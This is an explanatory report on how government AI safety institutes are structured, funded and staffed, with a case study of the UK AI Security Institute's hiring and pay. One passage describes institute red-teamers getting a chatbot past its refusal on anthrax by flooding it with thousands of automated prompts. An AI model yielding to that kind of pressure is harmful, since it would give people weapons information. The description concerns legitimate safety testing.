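# Designing government-funded AI safety research institutes to retain researchers and avoid mediocrity

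## What these institutes are and how they lose quality

An AI safety institute is a government-funded body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and ways to reduce them, and advises the state. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The institutes need people who understand frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, but the companies that build those models want the same people and pay them far more. States therefore have to work out how to fund and organise an institute so that good researchers stay and the work stays good. Governments faced this problem before AI, and have run research laboratories for more than a century with mixed results.

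### What the institutes do and where they are

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that each is a technical body inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Their main work is safety evaluation, in which staff give a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, and try to defeat the developer's safeguards. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 described four specialists at the British institute who asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The institute passes such findings to the developer, who tries to fix the weakness, ideally before releasing the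 model.

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, also briefs ministers and allied governments and does its own research, for instance on how to keep control of an AI system whose aims differ from its operators'. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that no British law requires a company to hand over an unreleased model, so testing before release depends on the developers' goodwill.

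The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the institutes' international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany announced its own institute on 31 August 2026, with two existing agencies forming its core. The Indian Express also lists India and China as having institutes. Araujo and colleagues hesitated to count China in 2024 because the network of Chinese organisations filling that role appeared to have little government involvement.

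Founding an institute is easier than making it good. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents and rated most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The method scores visible arrangements, so it could easily overlook a weak team at a well-resourced institute.

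### Legal forms and the powers that go with them

Some institutes are part of government departments and others are independent of government (*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 2025). Four legal forms cover most of these arrangements.

A unit inside a ministry is not a separate legal entity. Its staff are civil servants, its money is part of the ministry's budget, and a minister can change its remit without going to parliament. The British institute is one such unit, inside the science ministry. An executive agency, a British variant, adds a chief executive and separate management, but the Cabinet Office's guide to setting up such organisations, the *Public Bodies Handbook*, still treats it as part of its department.

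An arm's-length body, or "non-departmental public body" in the handbook's terms, has a legal personality and a board. The department usually sets a strategic framework and pays a grant. Ministers normally appoint the chair and the other non-executive board members, and expect to be consulted about the chief executive. The body hires the rest of its staff itself. Its staff are not usually civil servants, but treasury limits on pay often come with the grant.

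A state-funded charity answers to trustees, who control hiring, pay and publication as far as the grant agreement lets them. The agreement can leave them little control. According to a handbook from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, government can set up charities that the national accounts still count as public sector. The handbook's signs of state control include a right to appoint or veto the leadership, and funding that gives government a say over how the charity spends it. Governments can also choose a looser arrangement and fund an existing non-profit. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had already founded, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Canadá e Alemanha se aliam por uma IA "a serviço da população"*.

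In a contractor-run laboratory, the state owns the site and pays the costs, while a university or company employs the staff. The US Department of Energy runs most of its national laboratories this way, including Los Alamos. Civil-service hiring rules don't apply to scientists there, but the state still decides the research programme, and the contract comes up for renewal.

| Form | Hiring | Pay | Budget | Publication |
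|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | Ministry, under civil-service rules | Civil-service scales, unless the ministry wins an exception | Part of the ministry's own budget | Ministry can hold work back |
| Arm's-length body | Own management; ministers appoint the chair | Own management, often within treasury limits | Department sets the grant; the board divides it | Own management, unless the founding terms reserve a say |
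| State-funded charity | Trustees and their managers | Trustees and their managers | Trustees, within the grant's conditions | Trustees, within the grant's conditions |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Contractor | Contractor, up to what the state will reimburse | State sets the programme and pays the costs | Contractor, after any security review |

The German debate gives reason to doubt how much an institute's legal form matters by itself. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue for a state-owned limited company. German rules forbid federally funded bodies to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND, a state-owned company that funds high-risk inventions, has its own statute, which allows it to decide on exceptions to this rule itself and to carry 30 per cent of its allocation into the next financial year.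 An AI institute with the same privileges could bid for researchers as quickly as private employers do.

But Pralle and colleagues concede that the company form does not itself bring any of these freedoms. Parliament has to write them into law, and it is an open question whether it could write similar ones for an ordinary public authority. The government, as sole owner, would also appoint the director and could issue instructions. The British institute, an ordinary unit of a ministry, already pays more than the rest of the civil service. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for its senior technical roles at $126,000 to $175,000, against $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's AI Office, which is also part of a larger administration. A government can grant or withhold each power separately, so an institute's legal form is a poor guide to which powers it has.

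### Three design choices

Underneath the legal forms lie three choices on which public research bodies differ, and whose effects their records make it possible to compare.

*Security of funding* is how long, and how firmly, an institute can count on its money. Core funding, which an institute receives as a whole for several years and divides internally, is the most secure. Grants for single projects are less secure, and leftovers from a department's budget are less secure still. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalled that Congress had never authorised or funded the American institute, which started on what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. The *Independent Review of the Research, Development and Innovation Organisational Landscape*, which the biologist Paul Nurse led for the British government, concluded in 2023 that sustained support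 is necessary to keep capabilities and staff, because a research programme may span several grants over several years. The worry is that secure funding also keeps poor work alive, because the money arrives regardless of results.

*Autonomy* is an institute's power to choose its research, staff, pay and publications without approval from officials or ministers. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, argues that stable funding, open research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings would give an institute some protection when governments change. The British institute was created by a ministerial decision, without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in its mandate in 15 months. Wählisch accepts, though, that decisions about acceptable risk are political and that a publicly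 funded body cannot stand entirely outside politics. An institute that exists to advise ministers also has to work on things they need to know, and full autonomy would let it stop doing that work.

*Career structure* covers how long posts last, who gets renewed or promoted, and on what grounds. A permanent post has no end date and makes dismissal difficult. A fixed-term post ends on a set date, even if it is renewable. Some people come for a tour of duty, a few years in government before they return to a company or university. Reich, for example, served for about nine months on loan from Stanford, at no cost to the government. A state can offer permanence in place of money, but everyone gets it, including people the state would not mind losing. Short terms have drawbacks too. Nurse found that universities usually decide the future of a researcher on a five-year fellowship after three or four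 years, which puts short-term pressure on what should be among the most creative years of a career.

### Why keeping staff and keeping quality are different goals

Retention is the share of researchers who stay from one year to the next. It is easy to count and publicize. Quality is harder to see, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, an institute may keep all its researchers because no other employer wants them. Mediocrity here means a lasting fall in the quality of an institute's people and work, which can happen while headcount and budget hold steady. A government needs some measure of quality to notice this decline, but the usual measures are all misleading.

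Publication counts reward volume. Nurse's review received complaints about a focus on the length of a researcher's publication record over the significance of the research. Publication counts are a further problem for AI safety institutes, which cannot publish some of their best work. The Canadian institute, in an essay that otherwise argues for maximum transparency, would withhold datasets on biological and chemical weapons and insights into breaking a model's safeguards. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so a count of its papers would miss that work.

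Citations come closer to measuring influence, but they take years to accumulate, so an institute's count can stay high long after the researchers who earned it have left. Grant income measures success at raising money, and Nurse found that it can do harm. British research grants often don't cover the full cost of the work, so winning more of them puts more strain on the same equipment and support staff. Some universities asked for less support than they needed to make their bids look cheaper. This evidence comes from universities, although the review reports similar problems in other publicly funded research.

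Practical results seem a more promising measure of quality for an institute whose job is testing. These include how many flaws its staff find in models and how many outsiders adopt its tools. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's software for running evaluations. But the number of flaws found also depends on how many the model has, so a weak team can find more than a strong one if it tests a more flawed model.

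Access to unreleased models is another possible sign of an institute's quality, but people interpret it in opposite ways. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that developers voluntarily open their models to the British institute because its research is excellent and they benefit from its competence. If so, continued access is evidence of quality. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully could lose its access, so continued access might instead be evidence of tact. Bitkom's explanation calls for some caution because its members include nearly all the global technology companies, though both explanations could be true of the same institute in different years.

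Judgement by outside experts who read the work itself is probably the best measure available, but it is slow. The field is also so small that many competent reviewers are former colleagues of the people under review or employees of the companies whose models the institute tests.

### Selective exit

Because quality is so hard to see, governments tend to watch staff turnover instead. A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how badly that can go wrong.

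A hypothetical institute has 100 researchers, of whom 20 are outstanding. Each year 30% of the outstanding researchers leave, because companies want them, and 10% of the others leave. The institute fills every vacancy immediately, and one recruit in five is outstanding, so new staff are on average as good as the original staff. In the first year, 6 outstanding researchers and 8 others leave. Their 14 replacements include an average of 2.8 outstanding researchers, which leaves the institute with 16.8.

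The decline slows as it goes on, because fewer outstanding people remain to leave. It stops when departures of outstanding researchers equal arrivals. Write *s* for the outstanding share of staff, *p* for the outstanding share of recruits, *a* for the yearly exit rate of outstanding researchers and *b* for that of the others. The balance is then

*sa* = *p* [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*]

where the left side is the outstanding researchers who leave and the bracket is everyone who leaves, and therefore everyone the institute hires. Solving for *s* gives

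*s* = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

With *p* = 0.2, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the share settles at 0.02 / 0.26, or about 7.7%. Most of the decline comes early, with the share down to about 10.4% after five years and 8.3% after ten. Over the same period, total turnover falls from 14% a year to about 11.5%, because the people most inclined to leave have gone. An official who tracked only headcount, budget, hiring standards and turnover would see the first three hold steady and turnover improve.

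This is selective exit, in which the strongest researchers leave at a higher rate than the rest. In the formula, only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects where the share ends up, so a measure that cuts all departures in the same proportion, as a general pay rise might, slows the decline without changing its end point. The table keeps recruits at one in five outstanding and varies the exit rates.

| Yearly exits, outstanding researchers | Yearly exits, others | Long-run outstanding share | Long-run turnover |
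|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| 15% | 5% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 2% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 42.9% | 21.4% |

An institute with permanent posts could resemble the row with 2.5% turnover if it kept its ordinary staff and did nothing to keep the best. Judged by turnover, the usual measure, that institute is the most successful in the table, but fewer than 2% of its researchers are outstanding. At the institute that loses a fifth of its people every year, more than 40% are. An institute with fixed-term posts could have those exit rates if managers renewed the strong researchers and let the others go, and if the strong researchers wanted to stay.

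Better hiring can offset selective exit, but the institute would have to more than double its original standard. To hold the share of outstanding researchers at 20% with exit rates of 30% for them and 10% for the others, it would need 6 outstanding people among every 14 recruits, or about 43%. In theory, training is an easier way to hold the share. The calculation so far assumes that nobody moves between the two groups, but researchers do improve. If 4% of the others became outstanding each year, about three people in the first year, that alone would keep the share at 20%. Researchers need time in post to improve, and Nurse argued that even a small extension of a junior researcher's training can raise their total output substantially. Short contracts therefore reduce the number of strong researchers an institute can develop itself.

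A less comfortable change to the assumptions concerns recruitment. The calculation supposed that one recruit in five is outstanding whatever happens inside the institute. Good researchers, however, often choose a workplace for its people. Suppose that strong recruits come only in proportion to the strong staff already there, so that *p* is always equal to the current *s*. The share in the following year is then

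*s* × [1 − (*a* − *b*)(1 − *s*)]

As long as *a* is larger than *b* and some staff are not outstanding, the bracket is less than one and the share falls every year towards zero. Starting from 20%, it reaches 16.8% after one year, as before, but 7.8% after five years and 2.7% after ten. Turnover also falls, towards 10%, so it looks best when almost no outstanding staff remain.

Real institutes probably fall between a fixed supply of strong recruits and a fully proportional one, since some people will come for the mission or the city whoever else is there. Bitkom's reading of the British experience is closer to the proportional case. It holds that the reputation and competence of the technical head and founding team largely determine whether an institute can attract qualified staff at all. If that is right, an institute that has lost its best people cannot recover by filling vacancies one at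 a time, and somebody has to bring in a group from outside. Bitkom therefore wants Germany to hire a technical head of international standing first, and to release the institute's funding, at least €100 million for the first two years, only in stages as top staff arrive. This condition would stop managers from filling posts with whoever was available, but the first strong candidates would have to join before most of the money was certain.

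## Why AI researchers leave public posts for companies

AI safety institutes are too new for economists to have measured who leaves them and why. The closest evidence comes from universities, which have been losing AI researchers to companies for two decades. Several research teams have tracked these moves. The comparison is imperfect because professors teach, many have tenure, and some of the universities are private, but universities and institutes recruit the same people and compete with the same employers.

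### Who leaves

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publications to employment records at the US Census Bureau to follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including people who had stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university or college, including hospitals and non-profits.

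The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from about 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to about 3.4% by the early 2020s, which is still lower than talk of a "brain drain" suggests. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. A university that tracked only the overall rate might have concluded that it had no problem.

The few academics who left for industry differed from those who stayed. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used a survival regression, which estimates how a person's characteristics affect their chance of moving at any given time. It found that academics were more likely to move to industry if their papers had more impact on average, or if they worked on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI. A follow-up with the same lead author, *The private sector is hoarding AI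 researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move.

In their essay *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier report from that follow-up that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in age as well as citations, so the ratio overstates how much a strong record alone raises the chance of leaving. In the Census data, researchers under 40 left at about twice the overall rate, whatever the quality of their work.

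In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) studied only professors. They searched LinkedIn profiles by hand and found 211 tenured or tenure-track AI professors in North America who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018, with one leaving in 2004 and 40 in 2018. At the universities that lost someone, the departing professors accounted for around 5% of citations to AI faculty between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% by 2018. Some of that rise may reflect more professors leaving each university. Still, three methods suggest that stronger researchers are more likely to leave, if citations are a fair guide to strength.

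### What the departures cost

Jurowetzki and colleagues compared the citations of researchers before and after they moved to industry with those of researchers who stayed in academia. The movers' citations rose at first, but this advantage shrank the longer they stayed in industry. A 2025 follow-up found that the movers' work became less novel and less influential.

Akcigit and colleagues made a stricter comparison, between academics who moved to industry and academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year, because people who change jobs may differ from those who stay. Three years later, those in industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, and their paper output had fallen by about 65% relative to the comparison group. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, and their chance of holding any new patent rose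 by only 6 percentage points. None of these studies can distinguish worse research from good research that an employer kept private, though the public loses access to the work in both cases.

Departures also hurt the students left behind. Gofman and Jin studied 504 AI company founders who had graduated from 84 universities, comparing each university with itself over time. When the share of tenured AI professors leaving rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, four to six years before a class graduated, that class produced nearly 5% fewer founders of AI companies. Its companies also raised 20% less early funding, a reduction of about $1.66 million each.

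Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect, probably because the students had already learned from the professors. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect either, though the university may have been about to deny some of them tenure. The founding of other information-technology companies did not fall, so a general decline at the affected universities is an unlikely explanation.

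Start-ups are a rough measure of research training, but the delay matters for an institute. When a senior researcher leaves, the damage to junior colleagues may take years to appear, and that year's staffing report may show only one departure and one replacement.

Gofman and Jin used the number of new PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships to check whether the best students avoided universities that had lost professors, and found no evidence that they did. This counts against the most pessimistic assumption about selective exit, that strong recruits come only in proportion to the strong staff already there. However, a famous university can attract students on reputation alone, which a new institute may lack.

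### Pay and computing

The companies' advantage predates the current boom. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when its models averaged 29 times the size of academic ones. Model size is a rough guide to computing power, and Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting priced out.

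The pay gap between industry and universities widened between 2001 and 2021, mostly among the highest earners. According to Akcigit and colleagues, pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised share options and capital gains.

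Offers have since gone well beyond these numbers. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, June 2025) reported salaries in the high six figures and even seven figures for new PhDs. Meta reportedly offered one researcher, a start-up co-founder, $250 million over four years, according to Sanders and Schneier. That is about twice what Bitkom wants Germany to set aside for its whole institute in the first two years. Such offers make the news because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary recruit receives.

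Spending on computing has grown on a similar scale. Sanders and Schneier put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, with $650 billion expected in 2026, much of it for data centres.

It is hard to tell whether pay or computing power attracts researchers more. After 2017, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published that year, which gave an advantage to firms with vast data and computing power. But top pay also rose over those years, and researchers who joined these firms usually got both higher pay and more computing power.

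### How much of the gap an institute has to close

An institute does not have to match company pay in full if researchers will accept less money for a job they prefer in other ways. Comparing the pay of people in different jobs is a misleading way to estimate how much less they would accept, because the most able researchers tend to get both more money and more freedom.

Two hypothetical scientists each have offers from the same two firms, one that forbids publishing and one that allows it. The firms offer the first scientist $100,000 and $80,000 respectively, and they offer the second, who is more capable, $150,000 and $120,000. If the first joins the firm that forbids publishing and the second joins the one that allows it, the firm that allows publishing will appear to pay 20% more, even though the second scientist gave up 20% in salary to publish.

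The economist Scott Stern found a way round this. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, collected the competing offers that postdoctoral biologists received before they chose a job, and compared offers made to the same person. In simplified form, the wage *w* in each offer follows

log *w* = *m* + *dS*

where *m* stands for everything about the person that raises all of their offers, such as ability, and *S* is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it does not. (Stern's study also covered other ways in which a firm can support science.) For two offers to one person, subtracting one equation from the other gives

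log *w*₁ − log *w*₂ = *d*(*S*₁ − *S*₂)

The term *m* has dropped out, so ability can no longer distort the result. A negative *d* means that the more scientific job pays less. Stern found a negative *d*, and it stayed negative when he left out offers from universities. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

Sanders and Schneier cite studies finding that researchers accept roughly 20% less pay for industry jobs that let them publish. The table compares that discount with the pay gaps that Akcigit and colleagues measured, in 2015 dollars. The last column shows the pay cut someone would take by moving from the industry salary to the university one.

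| AI researchers compared | Industry | University | Pay cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average woman, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 | 32% |
| Average man, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 | 41% |
| Top 1%, 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 | 49% |
| Top 1%, 2021 | $1,940,000 | $392,000 | 80% |

These rows compare different people, the problem Stern set out to avoid, and the university averages include PhD students and part-time teachers. Data on people who changed jobs give a better figure for the typical case. Academics who went to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar academics who changed universities, so staying in academia would have meant earning about 39% less.

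A 20% discount for freedom to publish covers about half of that pay cut. An institute that offered this freedom and paid 30% more than a university would therefore match a company's offer to the typical mover. For someone at the 2021 top industry salary, it would still have to pay about $1.55 million. If other attractions were each worth a further 20%, an institute that paid university salaries would need a little over one of them to match a company's offer to the typical mover, and a little over six for the top earner.

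An institute can thus compete for good researchers in general, and the British institute's special pay scale is an attempt to do so. An institute cannot outbid companies for the very top researchers, for whom the pay gap is widest. Those researchers will leave at a higher rate than their colleagues unless they care unusually little about money. It can also hire strong researchers before companies recognise their ability, but this is getting harder if companies are already offering seven figures to new PhDs.

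The 20% figure also needs care because Stern studied biologists more than two decades ago, and an average hides large differences between people. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without extra pay, but that more capable and better-trained scientists wanted more money to do so. This helps an institute that lets its researchers publish, since these more capable scientists are the ones it most wants to keep.

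However, freedom to publish is an advantage only over employers who refuse it. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers' chance of publishing fell by about a third after they moved, so many of them still published. An AI safety institute also has to hold back some findings, so it may offer less freedom to publish than a university does.

### What else an institute can offer

Institutes only partly control pay, but managers usually have some say over how to divide the money. Sanders and Schneier advise universities not to bid for star researchers. They would raise pay for junior researchers and limit its growth at the top, because they argue that teams do the most important science. They cite evidence that papers from larger collaborations have more impact. That evidence does not show that team members are interchangeable, and limiting top salaries would widen the gap with company pay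 where it is already widest. Their case for higher junior pay is stronger, because younger researchers are the most likely to leave.

Universities can also keep researchers by letting them work for a company at the same time, which institutes will find hard to copy. Of the 211 professors whom Gofman and Jin counted, 70 kept a university post while working for a company or their own start-up. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of academic AI researchers in the Census data held more than one job, up from 9.9% before. An institute that tests a company's models can hardly let its staff draw a second salary from that company.

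Governments can buy computing power, though not on the companies' scale. An institute needs less of it than a developer does, because testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Research into new ways to train models safely needs more than testing does, so a shortage would probably drive those researchers out first.

Access to unreleased models is the one attraction a government safety institute has that few other public employers can offer. University researchers seldom have it. Company researchers mainly have access to their own employer's models, whereas institute staff may see those of several rival developers. Any estimate of how much pay researchers would give up for this access is a guess. An institute could also easily lose it where it depends on the developers' goodwill.

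Institutes have more control over researchers' colleagues and working conditions. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes a study of high-ability graduates who joined start-ups and earned roughly 20% less than their peers in established firms. They highly valued autonomy and the chance to work with cutting-edge technology. An institute could offer both if its ministry allowed the autonomy and its computing budget covered the technology. However, these graduates had chosen start-ups, so their preferences may not be widespread. Start-up employees also often hope to make a fortune from shares, which no government can promise.

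Mission is also a factor, although it is harder to put a monetary value on. Some people will take less money to make AI safer or to serve the public. But the large AI companies also employ safety researchers, who can believe they are doing the same good on a higher salary. An institute's mission is most distinctive when the institute does work that a company cannot credibly do for itself, such as publishing an independent judgement of the company's model.

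Immigration rules can keep researchers out of public posts altogether. In the 2010s about 55% of AI researchers in American industry were born abroad. US federal civil-service posts are generally open only to citizens, so an institute that hires through the civil service usually cannot employ those who have not been naturalised. Managers can require security clearance only for posts that need it and, where the law allows, hire foreign researchers through a university or contractor.

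If these attractions were strong enough to offset pay, some researchers would be moving the other way, as a minority did in the past. About 70% of the academics who went to industry stayed there over the next five years, which suggests that up to 30% returned to a university, although some may have dropped out of the records. The data end in 2021 and count non-profits as industry, so they don't show how many researchers have moved from companies into public or non-profit safety work.

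For 2026, there is more evidence of new funding than of researchers leaving companies. Canada and Germany promised the non-profit LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, which would let it bid for company researchers. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, came from a university, and Gofman and Jin quote him as having said in 2017 that universities and governments could never match private salaries. The company researchers who do move are a self-selected group who have accepted a large pay cut, which some can afford because of what a company has already paid them.

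## The UK AI Security Institute

Some company researchers have taken pay cuts to work for the British government. The AI Security Institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind since 2023, although pay is capped at £145,000 for everyone below its top leaders. The institute is part of a ministry, but it hired them under exceptions to the civil service's usual rules on hiring and pay. Its research record suggests that the exceptions worked. It is much harder to tell whether the institute can keep the people it hired, because there is little public evidence on who leaves.

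### From taskforce to "startup"

The institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce of officials, modelled on the government's COVID-19 vaccine unit. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), then prime minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a month later and got each to promise access to new models before release. No other country had such an agreement at the time.

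In its first 11 weeks the taskforce recruited professors from Cambridge and Oxford and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio. That November, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which is now called the AI Security Institute. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and planned to open an office in San Francisco, partly to reach more of the people it wanted to hire.

The AI Security Institute says on its *About* page that it is designed "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of a private company. Legally, it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers have since changed its name, remit and parent department.

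### Hiring without open competition

British government departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, but the specialists the institute wanted were used to companies where new hires started about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission regulates civil service hiring, and its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute got round this problem.

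The solution relies on section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The science ministry had to make a business case. It argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked the specialised skills the roles required.

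The Commission then piloted the "Class Approval", which lets the institute hire a small number of people for an approved type of role through an approved recruitment method. Candidates skip the open contest but must still take technical and behavioural interviews. In return, the institute reports regularly on its use of the approvals, and the Commission checks that it keeps to the conditions. As the institute's reporting improved, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the ministry's allowance of exceptions. It has since offered Class Approvals to other organisations.

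The Commission publishes all the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (roughly director level) and above. Most researchers rank below that, so the list does not show how many of them the institute hired through exceptions.

The Commission describes exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills "for a fixed period", but does not say how long that is. When the period ends, the ordinary rule applies again, so a researcher who wanted a permanent post would normally have to compete for it. This hardly matters to someone who plans to stay only temporarily, but it could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to move a family to London.

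Applicants for technical posts submit a CV and a short statement, sit one or two skills tests and attend two to four interviews, including one with the leadership, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The process is demanding, but it depends on the institute's own staff to recognise talent, so if the strongest researchers left, weaker ones would choose their replacements. The Commission would be unlikely to notice, because it checks whether the institute followed the agreed procedure.

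The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Not every post needs security vetting, but the more common checks usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A new arrival may therefore have to wait years before working on the most secret material.

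### A civil service salary, doubled

The institute pays technical staff an ordinary civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance" of roughly the same size. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, so in practice it is extra salary. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advert for a post at the institute, gives the full pay scale.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
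|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

(The range that *Regulating AI Agents* gives as base pay for senior roles seems to match the totals for Levels 5 to 7, allowance included.)

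The government pays pension contributions of 28.97% on base salary but not on the allowance. At Level 7 this comes to about £19,900 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the allowance were included.

The allowance also affects pay rises. An advert that the job site Jobijoba stored in April 2025 shows the same totals as the table. The institute has since advertised Level 3 posts with a base of £39,850, which is £4,130 higher, and an allowance £4,130 lower. The rise in the civil service base therefore left total pay unchanged, apart from a slightly larger pension contribution, and an unchanged total loses value in real terms while prices rise.

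The £145,000 maximum is about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report that described the anthrax test. After inflation, that is close to what the average AI researcher in American industry earned in the 2010s, but less than a tenth of what the top 1% there earned in 2021. If researchers would accept 20% less pay for the freedom to publish, a Level 7 post could match a company offer of about £181,000. Many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars.

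Level 7 also has a single salary instead of a range, so a researcher at that level who receives a better offer cannot get a pay rise without promotion to the senior leadership. This leaves the least room for rises among the researchers companies most want to hire, so they can be the ones who leave even though the pay scale is generous by public-sector standards.

Some people give up more than salary to join. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, was possibly heading for $900 billion.

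### Four budget figures and one period

The institute is well funded compared with its peers. The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

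The institute's published budget figures are hard to combine because only one has a stated time period. In January 2025, TIME put its public funding at £100 million, without a yearly breakdown. The institute itself reports £66 million per financial year and "long-term resourcing commitments" of unstated length. In May 2026, the New York Times gave a total of £360 million. That is about five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, so it probably includes both past spending and promised funding.

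In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million in its annual Budget, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Neither that report nor *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, specifies the period the money covers. Spending it all in one year would nearly triple the institute's budget, while spreading it over four years would add £30 million a year, or about 45%. Spreading it would do more for retention, because a manager cannot safely promise a researcher a four-year post with one year's money.

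The same Budget funded other public bodies that will need similar people. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and techUK lists £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. Unless public bodies coordinate their hiring, they could soon be bidding against one another for the same specialists.

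### How many people work there, and how many leave

Published staff counts differ partly because they cover different groups. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which probably refers only to technical staff.

Neither the *About* page nor the *Careers* page gives a turnover rate, a typical contract length or any account of where leavers go. The institute has advertised six-month contracts for some junior posts, aimed at recent graduates and early-stage PhD students. Some staff also call their time there a "tour of duty".

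Departures are easy to miss while an institute is growing. If every technical employee stayed three years, an institute with 100 of them would have to replace about 33 a year. The UK institute has hired faster than that, taking on 23 researchers in just over three months between October 2023 and February 2024, when it was new and had the prime minister's personal backing. Steady departures would do little harm if it could keep recruiting at that pace and standard.

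Three people ran the institute within about a year. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI at the science ministry in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replaced him. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over.

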